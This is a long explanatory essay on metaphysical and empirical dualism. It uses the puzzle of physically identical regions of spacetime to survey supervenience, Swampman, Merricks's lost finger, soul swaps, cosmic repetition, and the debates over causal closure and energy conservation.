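# Metaphysical and Empirical Dualism: Can Physically Identical Regions of Spacetime Differ in Mind?

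## What are the two dualisms, and how do they differ?

The mind-body problem is the problem of how minds relate to the physical world. One way to pose it is to imagine two regions of spacetime that match in every physical respect, with the same particles and fields, arranged and changing in the same way over the same length of time. Suppose one region contains a woman who is in pain because she has just stubbed her toe. The other contains her physical duplicate, who hops and swears just as she does. Could the duplicate feel nothing, or something else, such as a tickle?

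Dualists hold that mind and matter are fundamentally different, but many of them think that physically identical regions of spacetime could never differ in mind in our world. The word "dualism" covers two largely independent claims. Empirical dualism is the view that mental things make matter behave differently than it would under physics alone. If that is right, then somewhere, presumably in brains, matter moves in ways that the laws of physics do not predict, and a good enough experiment could detect this. Metaphysical dualism is the view that mental facts are something further that the physical facts do not necessitate, whether or not this affects how matter behaves. A metaphysical dualist need not expect any experiment in physics or neuroscience to come out differently.

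The literature has no settled pair of terms for this contrast, so "metaphysical dualism" and "empirical dualism" are labels of convenience. Existing terms (interactionism, naturalistic dualism, failure of supervenience) divide the views slightly differently.

### The standard terms

"Consciousness" is the most confusing term. As the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) notes in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, people use the word for the ability to tell stimuli apart, report information or control behaviour. Here it means experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to feel pain or see red. The psychologist Julian Jaynes argued that people some three thousand years ago were not yet conscious, because they made big decisions by listening to voices they took for gods. The logician John Burgess (2024), in *A Logician's Perspective on the Relation Between the Mind and Body*,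 answers that this makes no sense if "conscious" means having experiences, since anyone who hears a voice is already having one.

Physicalism, which many writers call materialism, is the view that everything is physical or is necessarily fixed by what is physical. For example, hurricanes differ so much in their make-up that no formula in the language of physics can translate the word "hurricane", but once every particle of the atmosphere is in place, the hurricane must exist too. Physicalists can accept that some words can't be translated into the language of physics, but they deny that these words describe anything over and above the physical.

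Dualists think the mind involves something beyond the physical, but they differ over what that is. Substance dualists believe in two things, a body and an immaterial mind. Property dualists believe in one thing with two kinds of property, so that the same brain has a weight and an electrical state and also has the further property of feeling pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003, last revised October 2025), writers often leave "substance" vague, and the word has at least two traditional meanings: something that can exist by itself, and a single thing that lasts through time.

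For the two regions, whether mind affects matter is more important than whether mind is a separate substance. Interactionism is the dualist view that mind and matter act on each other. Epiphenomenalism is the dualist view that matter produces experience but experience has no effect on matter. The Victorian biologist T. H. Huxley compared the mind to the whistle of a steam locomotive, which does nothing to move the train. Chalmers points out that substance dualists and property dualists can each take either side. Many philosophers reject interactionism because they accept causal closure, the claim that every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. If closure holds, a non-physical mind could at most be an additional cause of events that already have sufficient physical causes, which some dualists accept. Closure is an empirical claim, and people still dispute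 it.

Supervenience is the technical notion closest to the puzzle about physically identical regions. The mental supervenes on the physical if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) illustrates the idea with a forger who copies an El Greco down to the placing of every molecule. The copy must share the original's shape, weight and pattern of colours, so those supervene on the microphysical details, but it need not share the original's price. Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, and much of the argument since then has been over the word "can" in the definition, because it could mean two things.

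Nomological possibility is what the laws of our world allow, including any laws that link brains to experience. Metaphysical possibility is what could have been the case at all, even under other laws of nature. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers uses the example of a cubic mile of gold and a cubic mile of uranium-235. Our laws of nature permit the gold but not a stable lump of uranium that size, though there is no contradiction in a world whose laws allow one. Supervenience can likewise hold nomologically but fail metaphysically. In our world, two metals cannot differ in how well they conduct electricity without differing in how well they conduct heat, but on the usual view this law of nature might have been otherwise.

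### Three questions that people run together

Empirical dualists hold that minds alter physical events, in the sense that a physicist who knew the complete physical state of a brain and every physical law would sometimes predict the wrong movement, or the wrong odds where the laws are probabilistic. Everyone else denies this. Physicalists agree that pain makes people hop, but they think the pain is itself a physical event, so the physicist's knowledge of the brain's physical state already includes it.

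*Could two identical regions in our own world differ in mind?* This is a question of nomological possibility, or what the laws of nature allow. Many dualists believe in psychophysical laws, basic laws that determine which experiences accompany which physical states. If such a law ties a certain brain state to pain, then the duplicate with the stubbed toe is in pain wherever she is in our universe, and a dualist can be as sure of this as any physicalist.

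*Is there a possible world physically identical to ours that differs in mind?* The psychophysical laws do not rule out such a world, because a world might have the same physics without them. The usual example is a world of zombies, imagined beings that are physical duplicates of conscious beings but have no experience. The best-known modern argument for dualism starts from the claim that we can conceive of such a world.

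The answers constrain each other somewhat. Whatever our laws allow is possible, so anyone who thinks that physically identical regions of our world could differ in mind should also accept a possible world that matches ours physically but differs in mind, unless the difference between the regions comes from their surroundings, in the way that a painting's history affects its price. Chalmers doubts that experience depends on surroundings in this way. He argues that surroundings affect what people feel only by changing what goes on inside them.

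| View | Do minds alter physical events? | Could identical regions in our world differ in mind? | Is there a possible world physically like ours that differs in mind? | Dualism in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesian interactionism | Yes | Not if laws tie minds to brains | Yes | Both |
| Soul theories | Usually yes | Yes, if nothing physical settles which soul a body has | Yes | Metaphysical, and usually empirical |
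| Chalmers's naturalistic dualism | No | No | Yes | Metaphysical only |
| Epiphenomenalism | No | Not if brains produce experience by law | Yes | Metaphysical only |
| Physicalism | Not beyond what physics already covers | No | No | Neither |

René Descartes held that the mind acts on the body, which makes him an empirical dualist. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a Cartesian dualist accepts some version of the claim that there is no mental difference without a physical one. If minds act on matter, differences between them tend to show up physically, and if two regions match physically over the whole period, any effects their minds had on matter were the same. A mindless world that matched ours physically would be peculiar for an interactionist, since something else would have to cause all the physical effects that minds cause here. Such a world is still possible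 in the broad sense, which is all the Cartesian needs.

Believing in souls does not commit someone to empirical dualism. In the Samkhya and Yoga schools of Indian philosophy, the soul is pure awareness, and on one reading it has no effect on the natural world. Gottfried Leibniz held that mind and body never act on each other and stay coordinated because God arranged it in advance. Many soul theories are distinctive in the middle column. If souls pass from body to body, as in the Bhagavad Gita and Plato, it is at least natural to think that the arrangement of the matter does not determine whose soul is in it. Two duplicates could then be different people, and might even feel exactly the same.

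Chalmers calls his own view naturalistic dualism. He compares it with the step James Clerk Maxwell took in the nineteenth century, when mechanical principles failed to explain electromagnetism and physicists had to accept charge and new laws as basic. Chalmers argues that a complete theory of the world likewise needs experience as a basic feature, along with laws connecting it to physical processes. These laws add to physics without changing its predictions. In *Dualism*, a chapter for a handbook on consciousness, Brie Gertler reports that naturalistic dualists generally concede that, given the laws of our world, consciousness does not vary independently of the physical.

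Chalmers's row is much the same as the epiphenomenalist's because, in 1996, he admitted that his view implied at least a weak form of epiphenomenalism, though he declined the name. He had set interactionism aside partly because it seemed to conflict with physics. By 2002 he thought that argument "much too glib", though he was still not much inclined to be an interactionist. The two dualisms are different enough that he could reopen the question of whether minds move matter without changing his case for metaphysical dualism.

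The physicalist's "no" to the question about a possible world physically like ours needs a small qualification, because physicalism is compatible with a possible world that has all our physics plus a few nonphysical ghosts. Chalmers therefore limits the physicalist's claim: a physical duplicate of our world must contain everything mental that ours contains, including the woman's pain and yours, but it may contain more.

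No row shows empirical dualism without metaphysical dualism, and it is hard to find anyone who holds that combination, but it seems coherent. Suppose certain arrangements of matter produce minds, these minds move matter in ways no physicist could predict from the parts, and, as some philosophers believe, the laws of nature could not have been different. Then the physical facts would necessitate the mental ones, but minds would still make matter behave differently than it would under physics alone.

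One family of views does not fit the table. Physicists describe mass and charge by what they do, and some philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, suggest that experience, or something from which experience is made, is the inner nature of whatever plays those roles. Chalmers says that this view arguably fits the letter of materialism but shares the spirit of its opponents. Whether it allows physical duplicates that differ in mind depends on whether that inner nature counts as physical.

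### From minds without bodies to bodies without minds

Descartes and recent dualists agree that mind and body have no necessary connection, but Descartes wanted to show that minds could exist without bodies, while recent dualists focus on bodies without minds. Burgess builds his history of the subject on this contrast. The Latin title page of Descartes's *Meditations* promised a proof that the soul is immortal, which the book does not contain. The French edition more accurately promised a proof of the "real distinction" between soul and body, a technical term meaning that one could exist without the other. Possibility was therefore already central to the argument in the seventeenth century, when it served a religious hope. Most recent dualists have no such hope to defend. Since Saul Kripke's lectures on necessity around 1970, and more so since Chalmers's book, they have argued from the possibility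 of living, talking bodies without consciousness.

They have also given up much of what Descartes believed. Burgess describes two principles that they commonly grant to the physicalist. One, his correlation principle, is that laws of nature link types of mental state with types of brain state. He cautions that this is far less secure than the conservation of electric charge, and that nobody has yet found an exact law of this kind. Philosophers make do with the pretence that pain goes with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. This is too simple, since other fibres also carry pain and C-fibres also carry itch. The principle is plausible because the approximations keep getting better.

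According to the uniformity principle, physical laws hold inside the skull exactly as they do elsewhere, with the same statistics where the laws are statistical. Burgess explains it with two balls of the same size rolling towards each other on a frictionless track. Two ping-pong balls will bounce apart differently from a ping-pong ball and a golf ball, even if the initial speeds are the same. Someone who recorded only size, speed and direction could not predict the outcome, because the laws involve mass. An empirical dualist thinks that physics similarly leaves out something needed to predict motion, namely feelings or souls. According to the uniformity principle, nobody will ever have to add these to physics to get the motions right.

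A dualist who grants uniformity accepts that minds do not alter physical events. One who also grants correlation accepts that physically identical regions of our world would not differ in mind. The only remaining dispute with the physicalist is then whether some other possible world is physically identical to ours but differs in mind. Burgess thinks there is such a world, but that it matters much less than philosophers suppose.

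This is far from what "dualism" once meant. Burgess recalls hearing his late Princeton colleague David Lewis, a physicalist, say more than once that the Victorians would have classed all present-day positions in the philosophy of mind as forms of materialism. He takes Lewis to have meant that for many Victorians the great issue was whether mind or spirit can change events in the material world, and that the difference between an epiphenomenalist and a physicalist would have looked trifling by comparison. The remark is an exaggeration if applied to the whole field, since the neuroscientist John Eccles and the philosopher Richard Swinburne both defended interactionism late in the twentieth century, and it still has defenders. But Lewis's remark fits the dualists Burgess has in mind very well.

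Some form of dualism remains a sizeable minority position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 22 percent of professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards dualism about consciousness, 51 percent towards materialism and 8 percent towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present in the basic constituents of matter. Burgess cites a different question, on which about half chose physicalism and a third non-physicalism. The 22 percent includes both interactionists and epiphenomenalists, so it doesn't show how many of these dualists the Victorians would have recognised as such.

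## What makes two regions physically identical?

The woman with the stubbed toe and her duplicate are physically identical, but that can mean several things. The philosopher Terence Horgan made one meaning precise in a 1982 paper, *Supervenience and Microphysics*. He proposed that, in worlds that share our physical laws, no two regions of spacetime, whatever their size and shape, can have exactly the same intrinsic physical features but differ in some other intrinsic feature. A thing's intrinsic features are those it has regardless of what lies around it, so being round is intrinsic and being three feet from a dog is not. If Horgan's principle holds and pain is intrinsic, then either both women are in pain or neither is.

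Most definitions of supervenience do not compare regions. Chalmers distinguishes local supervenience, which compares individuals, from global supervenience, which compares entire universes. Two physically identical animals might differ in fitness because they live in different places, or belong to different species because their ancestors differed, so fitness and species do not supervene locally on the physical. They could still supervene globally, since two universes that matched in every physical detail would also match in their habitats and family trees.

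Global supervenience alone is a weak requirement. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pointed out that if another universe differed from ours by one ammonium molecule on Saturn's rings, minds there could be wildly different from ours without violating it, because the two universes would not be exact physical matches. Horgan's principle is stricter, because a region around the woman could match its counterpart even if the universes differed near Saturn.

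"Physical" must also exclude anything fundamentally mental. Chalmers uses the word for the fundamental properties that a completed physics would mention, such as mass, charge and position, and he counts the basic laws among the physical facts. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, reports a complication raised by Robert Adams and Richard Swinburne: if experiences are fundamental, the most basic laws may have to mention them. If that made pain count as physical, physically identical regions would match in pain by definition, and the question of whether they could differ would be trivial.

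### Matching for a moment or for an hour

Suppose the two regions are snapshots of noon, just before the friend asks whether it hurts. A useful snapshot has to include how every particle is moving as well as where it is. The two women are physically identical, but only one is in pain. The definition allows them to give the friend different answers, because it only requires them to match at noon.

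If the laws of physics are deterministic, the same light and sound reach both women, and minds do not interfere with matter, then the women must give the same answer. If their answers differ, at least one of those conditions has failed. A car horn might have startled one of them. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, some events happen by chance, and a chance event in a nerve cell might have changed one woman's answer. Or a mind might have caused the difference, as empirical dualists believe. A single mismatched pair would therefore prove little. But if physicists could calculate the odds of a "Yes" from the snapshot, and the answers of many pairs departed from those odds, they would have evidence for empirical dualism.

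Now suppose that the regions last from noon until one o'clock. Each region then contains the friend's question, the woman's "Yes", her wince, her diary note and the readings of a scanner around her head. These are all physical events, so they match by definition, whatever the women feel. A better scanner inside the regions would also have to give the same reading in both. The formal argument that no experiment could reveal a difference in what the women feel starts from this fact.

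The regions need to match physically only for as long as they last. If minds can move matter and the women's minds still differ when the regions end at one o'clock, one woman might cry out a minute later while the other reaches for a biscuit. A physical match rules out such a difference only if the regions include all the later effects.

### Differences that come from the surroundings

If each region contains only the woman's body, her surroundings may differ. Physically identical regions can then differ in mind even if dualism is false, because some facts about a mind are partly facts about the world around it.

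Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, from 1975, is the standard example. It is a planet like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical make-up. Their word "water" refers to that liquid and ours refers to H₂O, even if nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Human bodies are mostly water, so a person on Twin Earth would not be an exact physical duplicate of anyone here, but Putnam also used metals. Suppose a woman and her physical duplicate both think, "I kicked the aluminium table." If the duplicate's community uses "aluminium" for molybdenum, she is thinking about molybdenum, so their thoughts differ even though their brains and sore toes are the same.

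Physicalists can accept all this, because the difference is in the woman's relation to a metal. The question about the two regions therefore has to leave out thoughts whose content depends on the surroundings and cover only what each woman's experience is like.

Donald Davidson's Swampman raises a harder problem because it concerns the past. In a 1987 paper, Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica goes home, greets his friends and writes philosophy. Davidson denied that it recognises anyone, since it has never met them, or that it means anything by its words or has any thoughts. Suppose lightning makes a replica of the woman a second before noon, sore toe included. If someone asks the replica whether its toe hurts and it says "Yes", that answer has no meaning on Davidson's view.

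Davidson's conclusion concerned thought and meaning, so it leaves open whether the replica's toe hurts. But some philosophers, including Fred Dretske, hold that experience also depends on a creature's history or its relations to its environment. On that view, a newly formed replica might feel nothing, even if everything is physical. Chalmers, who holds the opposite view, cites hallucinations and illusions, in which experience follows the state of the brain rather than the scene in front of it. These cases are good evidence that experience doesn't depend on present surroundings, but weaker evidence that it doesn't depend on history, because people who hallucinate have had ordinary lives. To be safe, the comparison should require the two women to have matching pasts and surroundings, which at the extreme means comparing two whole universes.

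### The lost finger

Trenton Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, argues without appeal to souls or zombies that conscious beings can differ from atom-for-atom duplicates of themselves. In his example, a woman accidentally cuts off her left index finger. The atoms in the rest of her body, which Merricks calls the finger-complement, have the same intrinsic features and the same spatial and causal relations to each other just after the cut as just before it. After the cut, those atoms make up a conscious person. If being conscious is intrinsic, and the atoms and their relations settle a thing's intrinsic features, then the same atoms already made up a conscious being before the cut. That being was not the woman, who still had her finger, so there would have been two conscious beings in her chair. The same reasoning about her thumb, her toes and each of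 her teeth would add many more.

Merricks thinks this is incredible, so he rejects the idea that the atoms settle the matter. On the doctrine he attacks, the finger-complement existed before the cut, because whether atoms make up an object depends only on the atoms and how they are related, and those atoms certainly make up an object afterwards. The argument does not depend on changes that follow the cut, such as blood starting to clot, since it works equally well if a single atom in the finger vanishes.

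Some philosophers think that people extend through time as they do through space, so that a person's childhood is literally a part of her. Merricks adapts his example to this view by comparing regions of spacetime. One woman lives exactly eighty years and is then instantly annihilated. Another matches her atom for atom for eighty years and then lives for ten more. The region containing the first woman's life matches the region containing the second woman's first eighty years, but the first region contains a whole person and the second only part of one.

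Theodore Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, replies that consciousness is not intrinsic. He calls a property maximal if, roughly, large parts of a thing that has it do not have it themselves. All of a house except one window is not a second house, although it would be a house if the window had never existed. Sider thinks that "conscious" works the same way. The finger-complement has a working brain and does everything the woman does, so the only reason to deny that it is conscious is that it is part of something slightly bigger that is conscious. He calls the property without this restriction "consciousness*". The finger-complement is conscious* both before and after the cut, and its atoms determine that it is.

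Merricks (2003) replies in *Maximality and Consciousness* that this only changes what the extra beings are called. There would still be many beings with rich inner lives where he is, and a haircut would destroy some of them. Sider's view also implies that people cannot tell by introspection whether they are conscious or merely conscious*. Sider's answer is that these beings share a brain and nearly all their parts, so they do not have separate streams of thought. That seems right to the extent that nobody suffers twice because she has a detachable finger, but it requires giving up the ordinary belief that only one thinker is sitting in her chair. Sider claims only that his opponent's argument should not persuade someone who already trusts physics to settle such matters.

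If Sider is right, we only need to require that the regions' borders not cut through a conscious being. If Merricks is right, no such restriction is enough. He adds the assumption that any object, with its parts, could exist alone, and concludes that two whole universes could match atom for atom while only one contained a conscious being. That would be metaphysical dualism as defined here. Alex Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, finds Merricks's argument plausible but worries that it leaves inexplicable differences in consciousness. He responds that microphysical facts can make a being conscious even though matching facts don't always do so, because outside factors can interfere.

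### Swapped souls

The two women might also differ in who they are. If persons are souls, one could imagine swapping the two women's souls without moving any particle. Zimmerman points out that belief in souls already conflicts with supervenience, because souls that lack the properties described in physics cannot differ physically, yet they think different thoughts.

Whether anyone would notice the exchange depends on what the souls take with them. If a soul kept its own memories and could move a body, the woman's new soul might be astonished by the room, and she would say so. But Immanuel Kant described how the change could go unnoticed. When an elastic ball strikes an identical one head-on, it passes on all its motion. A soul might likewise pass its whole state of mind to its successor, which would then seem to remember a life it never led. Critics of dualism argue from this that if people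 are souls, nobody could know that a friend is the same person from one minute to the next. Zimmerman replies that we can just as easily imagine a near duplicate replacing a physical object unnoticed, yet we still recognise our own furniture. John Locke avoided the problem by separating the person from the soul, so that one person could survive a succession of souls if her memories carried on.

Souls also face a pairing problem. Identical guns fired in a row hit different targets because they are in different places. Descartes's souls have no position in space, so it is unclear what ties one soul, rather than another, to one of two identical bodies. Some dualists reply that a soul may simply have the power to act on one particular body. Others, such as William Hasker, hold that a working brain generates its own soul and that the soul is located in space. On this view, each of the two women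 would have her own soul from the start.

Claims about supervenience normally concern only qualities. Merricks, for instance, allows two objects made of matching atoms to differ in which object each of them is. Two women with exchanged souls and identical pains would therefore be no exception to Horgan's principle. The relevant question for the two regions is whether the women feel anything different, and in this case they do not.

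### Could an exact duplicate exist?

Nobody could make one by scanning the woman and building a copy. The no-cloning theorem, proved in 1982, rules out any machine that copies an arbitrary unknown quantum state. The overlap between two quantum states is a number *x* that is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. Suppose a machine could copy either state onto a blank. The overlap between the two possible results would be *x*², because each result contains two copies. But quantum processes never change overlaps, so *x* must equal *x*², which is true only if *x* is 0 or 1. A machine can therefore copy states from a list of perfectly distinguishable ones, but not arbitrary unknown states.

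The theorem rules out copying, but two systems can still be in the same state by chance, and physicists routinely prepare many atoms in the same known state. In principle someone could build both women by the same procedure, though nobody knows how to do this for something as complicated as a brain.

Quantum entanglement also complicates what a match means. Two particles are entangled when their joint state contains more than their separate states. Suppose one pair of electrons always gives opposite spins when both are measured along the same direction, while another pair gives opposite spins along the vertical but the same spin along any horizontal direction. Each electron, taken alone, gives random results in every direction, so any one of the four exactly matches any other, even though the pairs differ. A brain constantly exchanges light, heat and molecules with its surroundings and is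 entangled with them, so two women could match internally but differ in their links to the outside. No established finding suggests that experience depends on those links, but if it did, this would be another case like Swampman, and the remedy would again be to match the surroundings too.

A much cruder copy could also talk and act just like the woman. A functional duplicate shares her organisation, meaning that its parts affect each other in the same pattern, but it may be made of different material, such as electronic chips that each do the job of one nerve cell. It would also say "Yes" when the friend asked whether it hurt. Physicalists disagree about whether it would be in pain, since some of them identify pain with a biological state that chips could not have. A mental difference between functional duplicates would therefore not be evidence for dualism, but one between physical duplicates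 with matching surroundings and pasts would refute physicalism. Chalmers thinks that in our world even functional duplicates have the same experiences, because he believes that the psychophysical laws depend only on organisation. He supports this claim with his fading-qualia thought experiment.

### Regions that repeat by themselves

If the universe is infinite, physical duplicates of our region may already exist. In *Many worlds in one* (2001), the physicists Garriga and Vilenkin argued that infinitely many regions have exactly the same history as ours. They considered regions the size of the observable universe, from about the time the universe became transparent to light until now, and argued that there are infinitely many such regions but only finitely many possible histories.

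The number of histories is finite because quantum mechanics limits how finely they can be distinguished. Histories that differ too slightly interfere with each other and do not count as separate alternatives. Classical physics has no such limit, so there would be infinitely many. To count histories, Garriga and Vilenkin divide spacetime into small cells and sort the average value of each physical quantity in each cell into one of a limited number of bins. The number of histories is then about the number of bins raised to the power of the number of cells. The universe is roughly 10⁶¹ Planck times old (a Planck time is about 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds), so dividing it into the smallest possible cells gives around 10²⁴⁴ of them (10⁶¹ to the fourth power, for three dimensions of space and one of time). For one simple field, the number of histories then has at most around 10²⁴⁴ digits. More realistic cells,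 the size of an atom, reduce the exponent in that number of digits from 244 to below 150.

The infinity of regions comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, explain that in most versions the inflating material grows faster than it decays, so inflation always continues somewhere. Each place where it does end looks from inside like an infinite universe with its own big bang.

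If there are infinitely many regions and finitely many possible histories, some history must occur in infinitely many regions, but it need not be ours. Ours is guaranteed to do so only if it has a probability above zero in each region and the regions develop independently. Garriga and Vilenkin think both conditions hold, since quantum mechanics gives some probability to anything that the conservation laws do not forbid. They call their argument plausible but far from a rigorous proof.

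Soler Gil and Alfonseca (2013), in *About the Infinite Repetition of Histories in Space*, are much less convinced. They point out that an infinite universe is a conjecture, and that in classical physics infinitely many planets need not repeat, because there would be an even larger infinity of possible histories. They also object that every history passed through the big bang, where energies may have been infinite, and that an expanding universe may keep making room for new histories. Those last two objections don't apply here, because the regions begin well after the big bang and last for a fixed time. The doubt about infinite space is more serious, because evidence for inflation in the part of the universe we can see does not show that inflation went on forever elsewhere.

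Even if the argument works, the women in the repeated regions are only approximate duplicates. Regions count as identical here if they have the same coarse-grained history, meaning that every quantity falls into the same bin in every cell. If experience depended on finer detail, these women could differ in mind without being a counterexample to physicalism. Garriga and Vilenkin also expect regions with identical pasts to diverge by chance alone, so one woman may say "Yes" at noon while her distant counterpart says "No". Neither answer would be evidence of a mind interfering with matter. Nobody could compare their answers at present, because no signal has had time to travel between the regions.

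### Two women, one pain?

If the two women feel exactly the same, it is natural to say that there are two pains, one for each woman. Nick Bostrom defends this answer for brains in identical states in *Quantity of Experience* (2006). He argues that if there were only one pain, then in a universe large enough to contain every possible brain state, hurting someone would add no pain that did not already exist. He also argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. If a computer running a mind gradually separated into two machines running in parallel, it could at some stage produce more than one experience but fewer than two.

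Vacchablogga's blog post *The identity of indiscernible experiences* (2019) argues that dualists cannot allow for two exactly similar pains at the same time. Two billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two because they are in different places. The post generalises this into the principle that no two things are exactly alike at the same time unless they differ in location. It argues that if dualism is true, experiences have no location. Nothing would then make two exactly similar pains at the same time distinct, so there would be only one.

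The blogger finds this conclusion absurd and takes it as a reason to reject dualism. The woman's pain came from stubbing her own toe. If her duplicate on the other side of the universe had the very same pain, the woman's pain would also have come from the duplicate's toe. And if a million people shared one agony, curing all but one of them would not reduce the amount of pain in the world.

The most obvious of a dualist's several possible replies is that the pains differ because they belong to different people. The blogger objects that having two owners does not turn one billiard ball into two, but concedes that the argument fails if facts about who is who are basic, as many believers in souls think they are. The post also counts anything with a location as physical, which excludes dualists like Hasker, who put souls in space. Property dualists have a simpler reply. They hold that pain is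 a property of a brain, and the two women have two brains in two places, so there are two cases of pain, just as there are two cases of weighing three pounds.

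## Does physics leave room for minds to move matter?

David Lewis, who rejected dualism, remarked in 1966 that the common man's dualism risks being refuted. Most people who believe in immaterial minds think that these minds have physical effects. On this view, the woman with the stubbed toe hops because she feels pain, and the pain is something more than her brain activity.

When she said "Yes", her tongue moved because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because nerve cells fired, and those cells fired because other cells released chemicals onto them. If empirical dualism is true, tracing these causes further back eventually leads to an event, perhaps the opening of a few protein channels in a cell membrane, that the earlier physical state of the world was not enough to bring about.

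The view is attractive because it takes the ordinary explanation of hopping at face value and lets feelings affect behaviour. William James argued in 1890 that if mental states did nothing, there would be no reason for them to have evolved. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), the physicist Adrian Kent gives James's argument as one reason for his significant, though not overwhelming, confidence that there are undiscovered laws of motion associated with consciousness. Physicalists reply that evolution favoured pain because pain is a brain state, and brain states affect behaviour.

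E. J. Lowe, himself an interactionist, sets out the usual argument against interactionism in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*. Its premises are that the physical world is causally closed, that some mental events cause physical events, and that the physical effects of mental causes do not generally have two independent sufficient causes. If all three are true, the mental causes must themselves be physical. Interactionists accept that mental events have physical effects, so they must reject either causal closure or the third premise.

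### How closure came to seem obvious

Closure was slow to become the majority view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Papineau thinks physicalism became popular in the 1950s and 1960s because clear evidence for closure, even inside living bodies, had only recently become available.

Papineau's history begins with Descartes, who thought that the total quantity of motion in the world, meaning size multiplied by speed, never changes. Speed has no direction, so a mind could steer a particle without breaking this rule. Leibniz realised that the conserved quantity is momentum, which does have a direction, and he thought that what we now call kinetic energy is conserved too. If two balls collide head-on and bounce apart along the same line, these two conservation laws determine the two unknown final speeds, so a mind has no room to affect the outcome.

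Newton's physics reopened the question because his laws describe how forces change motion but do not list all the forces that exist. A physiologist could therefore add vital or mental forces to gravity without contradicting him. The conservation of energy, which Hermann von Helmholtz and others established in the 1840s, restricted such forces but did not exclude them, since a mental force might store energy and give it back, as gravity does. Papineau first expected closure to follow from conservation laws alone, but came to think that it depends on which conservation laws one accepts.

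On his account, physiologists and biochemists supplied the missing evidence in the first half of the twentieth century. They worked out how enzymes drive the chemistry of cells and how nerve cells produce electrical signals, without needing a special force. Meanwhile, physicists were explaining more and more apparently distinct forces, such as friction and chemical bonding, in terms of a few basic ones.

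Papineau, writing with Barbara Montero in 2016, said that physiologists had by then established that all physical effects have physical causes, even in brains. That is too strong. Much of the work on nerve signals used giant nerve fibres from squid, and nobody had traced every physical cause of a person's decision to speak. Physiologists did have a good inductive argument. Ordinary chemistry and electricity explained the parts of the nervous system they had examined, so the same was probably true of the rest.

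### Would a mind break the conservation of energy?

Leibniz's objection survives in a modern form:

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

Cucu and Pitts (2019), in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, explain that the second premise means energy is conserved locally, so the energy in any region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. A brain takes in sugar and oxygen and gives off heat, so its energy is not constant. They compare energy to the number of people in a room where nobody is born or dies, which changes only when someone enters or leaves.

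Many dualists have tried to show that a mind could influence the brain without violating conservation of energy. One proposal is that the mind moves energy from one place in the brain to another and leaves the total unchanged. But conservation is local, so energy cannot disappear from one place and reappear in another without passing through the space between. Another proposal is that minds have their own kind of energy, which they exchange for physical energy. Cucu and Pitts ask what rate of change in a belief would balance a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second, a question nobody knows how to answer.

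In 1992 Lowe suggested that a mind might slightly alter a constant of nature, such as the charge on the electron, inside the brain. He thought that this would avoid creating energy. A spring shows why it does not. The energy in a stretched spring is ½*kx*², where *k* is its stiffness and *x* is how far it is stretched. If a mind stiffened the spring while it was stretched, the spring would contain more energy than before, though nothing had pulled on it. Cucu and Pitts do the equivalent calculation for a simple field, φ, whose constant *k* is allowed to vary, and find that

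rate of change of energy density + net outflow of energy = ½φ² × (rate of change of *k* over time).

Wherever *k* stays fixed, the right-hand side is zero and energy is conserved. Wherever a mind changes *k*, energy appears or disappears.

This is an example of a general result that the mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918. Roughly, a system's energy is conserved if and only if the laws governing it are the same at all times, and its momentum is conserved if and only if they are the same in all places. A mind that acts on one woman's brain at noon, and not on the Moon or in the year 1200, makes some times and places different from others. Cucu and Pitts therefore accept the first premise of Leibniz's objection and reject the second. On their view, energy is conserved when and where no mind acts on matter, and not otherwise, so engineers can still rely on conservation in machines that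 no mind acts on. They add that Leonhard Euler, who first formulated local conservation laws in the eighteenth century, was a staunch interactionist.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that physics proves energy to be conserved in brains. Noether's theorem implies that energy is conserved if the laws are the same at all times, and an interactionist denies that they are, in the relevant sense, wherever there are minds. But evidence can support the second premise without a proof. Physicists have found energy to be conserved in a huge variety of systems, which is a reason to expect the same of brains. Cucu and Pitts concede that exempting the brain for no reason would be as arbitrary as exempting Venus. They think that interactionists have reasons, so the strength of the objection depends partly on how good those reasons are.

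Direct measurements of animals' energy use are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of mind on matter. In the 1890s the physiologist Max Rubner kept dogs in a heat-measuring chamber and found that the heat they gave off matched the energy from their food to within about one per cent. A mind that moved a few molecules would change the total by far less than that.

Some dualists have looked to general relativity for help. Robin Collins argued that energy is not conserved in Einstein's theory, so minds that move matter would not violate its conservation. Pitts, in *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), argues that the theory does have conservation laws and makes interaction harder. According to Closer to Truth's *Interactive Dualism*, he shows that in the simplest case a mind's influence would have to be the same everywhere and at all times, and therefore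 zero. This is a serious difficulty for interactionism, especially since Pitts is a careful defender of the view.

### Could an undiscovered force act on neurons?

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, Carroll (2021) argues that physicists already know every particle and force that makes a difference in everyday life, including in brains. The theory that describes them, often called the Core Theory, combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll accepts that physics is incomplete, since dark matter, for instance, lies outside the theory, but he argues that whatever physicists discover next will be too weak, too rare or too short-lived to affect a person.

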